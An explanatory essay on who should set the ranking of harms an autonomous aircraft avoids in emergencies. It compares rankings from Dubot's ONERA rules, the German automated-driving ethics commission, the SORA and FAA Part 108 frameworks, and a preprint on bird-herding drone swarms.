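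A regulator owns no aircraft, sees accidents across many fleets, and can require the same order of everyone. It has a subtler bias, because an aviation authority deals mostly with people who fly. It would probably find it natural to rank a collision with a manned aircraft above hitting a person on foot, as the published line-up list does, while a trade union for airport workers might not. Regulators are also slow to act on machines that don't exist yet. In 2014, Webster and colleagues described a stalemate in which manufacturers wanted settled regulations before they invested, and regulators seemed reluctant to write them before such aircraft were in routine use. During such a stalemate, the manufacturer sets the ranking by default.

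Legislatures have the best claim to decide whose losses count for more, and voters can remove their members. They could settle a broad question, such as whether a stranger's greenhouse outranks the operator's aircraft, but they are unlikely to write a list of concerns for emergency avoidance. They also hear more from operators, who know they have a stake and can lobby, than from the people an aircraft will one day land on, who do not know it yet.

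The public bear much of the risk and may gain little from the flight, so they have a strong claim to a say, but they aren't impartial either. Residents under a route would want the aircraft to come down somewhere else, and passengers in an air taxi would want it to protect them first. For an air taxi, "do not damage self" is largely about protecting the people on board. The 2013 order, written for an aircraft with nobody in it, ranks that principle below avoiding harm to animals.

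An explicit ranking makes it easier to work out who should answer for an accident, whoever sets it. If an aircraft lands among people because its planner failed to detect them, the fault lies with the planner or its sensors. If the planner detected them but the policy ranked people too low, the fault lies with whoever set the ranking. If the aircraft ran short of fuel because nobody filled the tank, the operator is to blame. This only works if somebody has signed off on the ranking. According to FLYING, expert guidelines written for the European Commission propose ethics review boards inside the companies that develop AI. Such a board could sign off on the ranking, but it would share the company's interest in the aircraft.

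### Priorities from existing sources

Designers could avoid inventing an order if they found one in the documents that pilots already follow. Dubot, in *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, a 2012 study from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tried this. It drew on the Rules of the Air, on the performance goals of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and on earlier codes for robots, including some from science fiction. The result was eight rules, which in shortened form are:

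1. Do not injure people, or let them come to injury without trying to prevent it.
2. Stay in contact with authorised people, such as the operator and air traffic control, and obey them.
3. Protect the aircraft itself and any other human property.
4. Behave predictably.
5. Follow the priority rules and emergency procedures of the airspace.
6. Know your own identity and status, and report them honestly.
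7. Do not significantly reduce the performance of the air traffic system.
8. Keep a complete record of your actions.

Exceptions written into the rules create the order. Rule 1 overrides rule 2, and both override rule 3. The first three rules also override rules 4, 5 and 7, which are not ranked among themselves.

Less of the ranking comes from aviation than one might expect. The Rules of the Air prohibit endangering persons or property in a single phrase. Dubot separated the two and put persons first, following the pattern of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Manned aviation seldom needs the distinction, because losing an aircraft usually means losing the people in it. This may also be why the 2013 researchers ranked the aircraft's own survival above property, but that reason doesn't apply when nobody is on board. Dubot considers the opposite idea, "sacrificability", under which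 a cheap drone might crash on purpose to avoid a greater danger. He also cites a 2007 estimate that only 30% of the regulations for manned aircraft apply unchanged to unmanned ones.

Dubot found it hard to set clear priorities for every aircraft and mission, except that safety always comes first. Yet he then offered a simpler set of three laws that ranks obeying authorised people first, avoiding danger to persons and property second, and behaving predictably third. He put obedience above safety because he thought the public might accept autonomous aircraft more readily if a human order could override any other decision.

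The change affects what an aircraft does when an operator orders it to hold its course but its sensors show a glider ahead. The aircraft turns away under the eight rules but flies on under the three laws. Which is better depends on whether the operator or the sensors are mistaken, but the ranking was reversed for an unrelated reason.

Dubot also worried that other airspace users might exploit the rules, for example by forcing their way past an aircraft they know will yield to protect human life. He relied on the flight records to expose this afterwards. The risk is a reason to keep a ranking secret, and Dennis and colleagues preferred to hide theirs from the planner. Publishing it still seems the better choice, because people can't approve or object to a ranking they haven't seen, and a pilot who abuses a published one leaves evidence.

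Pilots' own practice is another source. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (2020), studied how US Navy helicopter pilots choose where to land without a landing pad. Pilots check the size and slope of the site, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the available engine power. Costello, a Navy commander, and Xu interviewed senior officers who qualify pilots to command a helicopter, and followed junior pilots through the process. They turned the procedure into a formal specification. Under it, the aircraft's controller may choose any spot that meets every requirement. If it reaches a limit, it switches to a fixed behaviour, such as abandoning the landing and holding at a set point.

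Four senior officers agreed that the resulting protocol was an adequate model of a fully qualified commander, provided that its assumptions held. Their agreement is better evidence than a programmer's intuition, although they had also supplied the requirements. But the criteria define an acceptable site and don't rank unacceptable ones. An aircraft without fuel needs such a ranking because, unlike a helicopter that can hold, it can't look elsewhere. The Navy relies on judgement for unexpected situations. A candidate completes 17 training events on these landings, totalling 36 flight hours, and a commanding officer still has to decide whether to trust the candidate.

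The clearest official ranking concerns cars. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published twenty rules for automated driving. Under these rules, when an accident is unavoidable, a vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. The commission held that a choice between one human life and another depends on the situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. It prohibited distinctions by age, sex or physical condition and ruled out offsetting victims against one another, though it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It also held that people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

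In 2021, the German parliament wrote the top of this ranking into road traffic law. A driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Ethan's line-up list is questionable by the commission's standards because it decides in advance between the people in a manned aircraft and a worker beside the runway. The rule against sacrificing others would also count against an air taxi that protected its passengers at the expense of people on the ground.

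Fisher gave FLYING a shorter ranking than the one in the 2013 paper: save human life first, then animal life, then property. In his example, a damaged aircraft can reach a car park beside a school, a field full of animals, or an empty road, and it lands on the road. The table applies each ranking to the low-fuel landing, assuming that a rule is either kept or broken and that nobody sends the aircraft a command.

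| Source | Gravest breach first | Choice in the low-fuel case | Own aircraft or other property |
|---|---|---|---|
| General order, 2013 | People; animals; own aircraft; property | Road | Protects the aircraft |
| Fisher's example | Human life; animal life; property | Road or power lines | No separate rank |
| Dubot's eight rules | People; orders; own aircraft and property | Road or power lines | Equal |
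| Dubot's three laws | Orders; people and property; predictability | Any of the three sites | No separate rank |
| German commission (cars) | People; animals and property | Road or power lines | No order given |

Four of the five rankings keep the aircraft away from the field with people in it. The simplest one doesn't, because it puts people and property in the same law. Only the researchers' own general ranking puts the aircraft ahead of a stranger's property, so it is hard to defend as a summary of what anyone else had agreed.

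### What aviation authorities require

Ethan relies on a ranking, but the US rule that lets a pilot break flight rules in an emergency doesn't specify what to protect first. Instead, it makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, and the FAA may ask for a written report afterwards.

International guidance on unmanned aircraft took the same approach. Dubot cites a 2011 ICAO circular that foresaw only remotely piloted aircraft joining the international system. Webster and colleagues quote ICAO guidance that a remote pilot is essential for flights near other civil aircraft. Costello and Xu write that an operator also remains responsible for the Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, when its radio link fails and it flies to a preplanned point and lands without evaluating the site. The flight's planner therefore chooses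 the landing point without knowing who will be there.

In Europe, operators usually assess riskier drone flights beforehand with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which a group of national aviation authorities developed. The 2019 edition counts three harms: deaths on the ground, deaths in other aircraft, and damage to critical infrastructure. Authorities may add others, such as environmental damage. The operator estimates the risk on the ground and in the air, then uses a table to combine the two into one of six levels of required assurance.

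SORA therefore lists harms but doesn't rank them. It helps decide whether a flight may take place and how reliable the drone must be, but not where the drone should come down when something fails. It also doesn't count the loss of the drone as a harm, so an operator can't use the drone's value to offset a risk to people.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation for comment in November 2025. It covers assurance, human oversight and ethical assessment, mainly for systems that learn from data, and does not rank harms. The proposal is more relevant to a planner that detects people in camera images than to Ethan's agent, which follows written rules. FLYING reports that EASA's earlier roadmap had called for ethical guidelines for aviation without ranking priorities.

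The United States has concentrated on how far drones may fly from their pilots. Under the current rules, known as Part 107, a pilot or a chain of observers must keep most commercial drones in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108. These would let operators routinely fly unmanned aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) out of sight and below 400 feet without a waiver, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026).

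The rule has moved slowly since then. In January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period with *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* to ask for more views on electronic conspicuity, the signals that let aircraft detect one another. The final version went to the White House for review on 10 July, but its text was not yet public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

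The 2025 proposal has rules about which aircraft must give way to which, but not about what an aircraft should hit if giving way fails. None of the European or American documents prescribes a ranking of harms for emergencies. Unless the final Part 108 does, a company could fly a 600-kilogram aircraft over people using a ranking that only its engineers have read.

### Designing the choice away

Luuk van Dijk, founder of Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control systems for autonomous aircraft, thinks the effort should go elsewhere. He told FLYING that nobody should build a system that has to choose "who to kill" every time it lands. He pointed out that human pilots rarely get to weigh two bad options calmly. A machine has an advantage because it can prepare a plan for a failure before it happens, whereas a person has to notice the problem, work through a checklist and then think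 of options. He also considers the problem less pressing in the air than on the road, where a driver has fewer ways to swerve.

Much of this is right, and the published emergencies support it. An aircraft that continually tracked the clear fields within reach would seldom have to choose between a crowd and a power line, because it would land while a better site was still available. The German commission shared this aim and required designers to prevent critical situations, but its rules still include a ranking for the cases that remain.

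Some cases will remain even for a prepared aircraft. In the simulated city landings by Ortiz and colleagues, five of twenty ended badly although the system was looking for safe sites. Height also limits which sites an aircraft can reach. In still air, an aeroplane that glides ten feet forward for every foot it drops can reach a site about nine kilometres away from a height of 3,000 feet. From 400 feet, the ceiling in the US proposal, it can glide only 1.2 kilometres, and in a dense city there may be no empty ground within that distance.

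The operator could refuse to fly there, or take a longer route over farmland. Either decision ranks the safety of people on the ground above a quick delivery. Van Dijk's approach moves part of the ranking from the emergency to flight planning, when there is more time and a regulator can inspect the route. This is a good reason to adopt it, but the stored plan still needs some way to choose when every reachable site is bad.

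An aircraft still needs a ranking when a person supervises it. Wisk plans to have an operator on the ground monitor each flight and direct where it goes. But Lovegren told FLYING that the aircraft can make immediate safety decisions itself, such as how to deal with failures, and those decisions require a ranking.

A ranked list of bad outcomes takes little effort to write, so designers can write one and still work to prevent emergencies. But a company with a well-ordered list may feel less pressure to avoid situations where it would be used. A regulator could guard against this by requiring operators to report each time an aircraft has to choose among plans that all violate at least one principle. Frequent reports would suggest a fault in route planning or maintenance, even if the aircraft chose well each time.

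### What approval can settle

If nobody has the authority to dictate the order of the principles, it seems natural to ask the people concerned. Rule-based systems appear to have an advantage here because people can read their values and "sign off" on them. Dennis and Fisher reject the view that a system approved in this way is correct by construction and needs no further verification.

Their main evidence is a smart home whose rules looked acceptable but stopped it from evacuating people in a fire. A five-line aircraft policy is simpler, but people could misread it in the same way. Someone thinking of a dented fence might agree that an aircraft should protect itself before property, but disagree that it should flatten a greenhouse to save its undercarriage. Dennis and Fisher note that small changes in how trolley problems are presented greatly change people's judgements, so approval depends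 partly on who writes the question.

People also disagree about the ranking. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), a preprint about drones that drive birds away from runways, describes the best-known attempt to ask the public, a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors thirteen scenarios in which a car could not avoid killing someone, and varied details such as the number and age of the victims. The researchers divided participants into three broad groups based on their answers, and called them Western, Eastern and Southern. An aircraft could fly from a country whose people approve of its ranking into one whose people don't.

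More careful consultation would help, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that it is always possible, because some systems may learn their users' values only after they enter service. Such learning would suit a smart home, where the users are also the people at risk. An aircraft's user is its operator, so if the aircraft adapted to the operator's preferences, the conflict of interest over the aircraft's own value would return, without any written record.

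Asking people about outcomes would be more useful than asking them about principles. In the four-site landing check, the researchers decided where the aircraft should land. A panel of residents, pilots and airport staff could decide this instead, and a model checker could then test whether the policy sends the aircraft to the sites they chose. The panel could cover all fifteen combinations of sites in an evening meeting. If the results didn't match the panel's choices, the designers would have to change the policy or explain why not. Any disagreement within the panel would show which cases were contested.

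Several parties could also share the work of ranking. A legislature or regulator could fix the few priorities in which companies have a stake, such as people above property and other people's property above the operator's aircraft. Manufacturers could translate these into concerns for each flight phase, and operators could add their own preferences at the bottom. Research on rulebooks at nuTonomy supports this arrangement, because researchers there proved that a rule added below all the others never overturns an existing preference. Somebody would still have to check the manufacturer's lists against the public order, since the 2013 lists ranked the aircraft's value differently from their own general order.

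### Penalties for frightening a bird

Animals come second in the general order of 2013, but none of the three published emergencies involves them. The bird preprint does involve animals, and it shows in detail how designers put a value on harm. It has not been peer-reviewed, and its drones have flown only in simulation, over a 20 by 20 kilometre area that includes the three runways of Sydney airport. The drones herd birds away from the runways towards a safe zone. A drone that stays too far away has no effect, while one that comes too close stresses the birds and may injure them or scatter the flock.

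The drones score each possible direction of flight with penalties. In the preprint's worked example, breaking up the drones' own formation gets a penalty of 41 to 70 points, and injury gets 121 to 130. Injury always gets the higher penalty, but the ranking is not strict, because the preprint also describes a way to let the two trade off. It divides the formation penalty by the injury penalty, which gives a ratio between about 0.32 and 0.58, and sets a "point of indifference" at 0.4. Below that point, injury alone determines the choice. As the ratio rises above it, keeping formation gains influence, and the drones may come to prefer it to avoiding an injury.

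The preprint adopts a value of 0.4 for illustration and gives no argument for it. At that value, with an injury penalty of 121, formation starts to count once its own penalty passes about 48. At 0.6, formation would never count, and avoiding injury would have lexical priority, like the higher ranks in Ethan. The designer's choice of value therefore determines whether the drones may injure an animal to keep their formation. The preprint also presents a second method, which heavily penalises some situations that the first treats leniently, and leaves the choice between them to the designer.

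Even a clearly stated value can change when it is translated into software. In one example from the preprint, a decision-maker believes that "a crash is a crash", however many birds or drones it involves. Constant penalties would express this exactly, but they would not indicate to the drones which direction is safer. The preprint's solution is to add a small amount to the penalty for each extra bird or drone. This makes the software slightly favor smaller crashes, which the decision-maker never asked for. Most people would welcome this change, but it was made for computational reasons, and someone who had approved the original statement would have no reason to look for it.

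The organisation that runs the drones has a large say in how the principles are ranked. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* defines its subject as justified confidence that identifying and reducing moral risks enables "mission success", and argues that ethics needs clear links to an organisation's objectives to get onto its board's agenda. This may well get a board's attention, but it also means that the airport, which benefits from clear runways, judges how much stress to the birds is acceptable. As some protection, the preprint calls for teams that challenge an organisation's values and assumptions, and it treats a risk assessment that leaves out the people it affects as a risk in itself.

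Someone has to represent birds when the ranking is set. A wildlife agency could set a minimum distance between drones and flocks, which biologists can measure and inspectors can check against flight logs. A numerical weight for harm to birds, such as 0.4, would be much harder to check. If keeping the minimum distance ranked below preventing harm to people and above preventing damage to the drone, a drone could fly closer to a flock to clear the path of an approaching airliner, but not to save its own battery.
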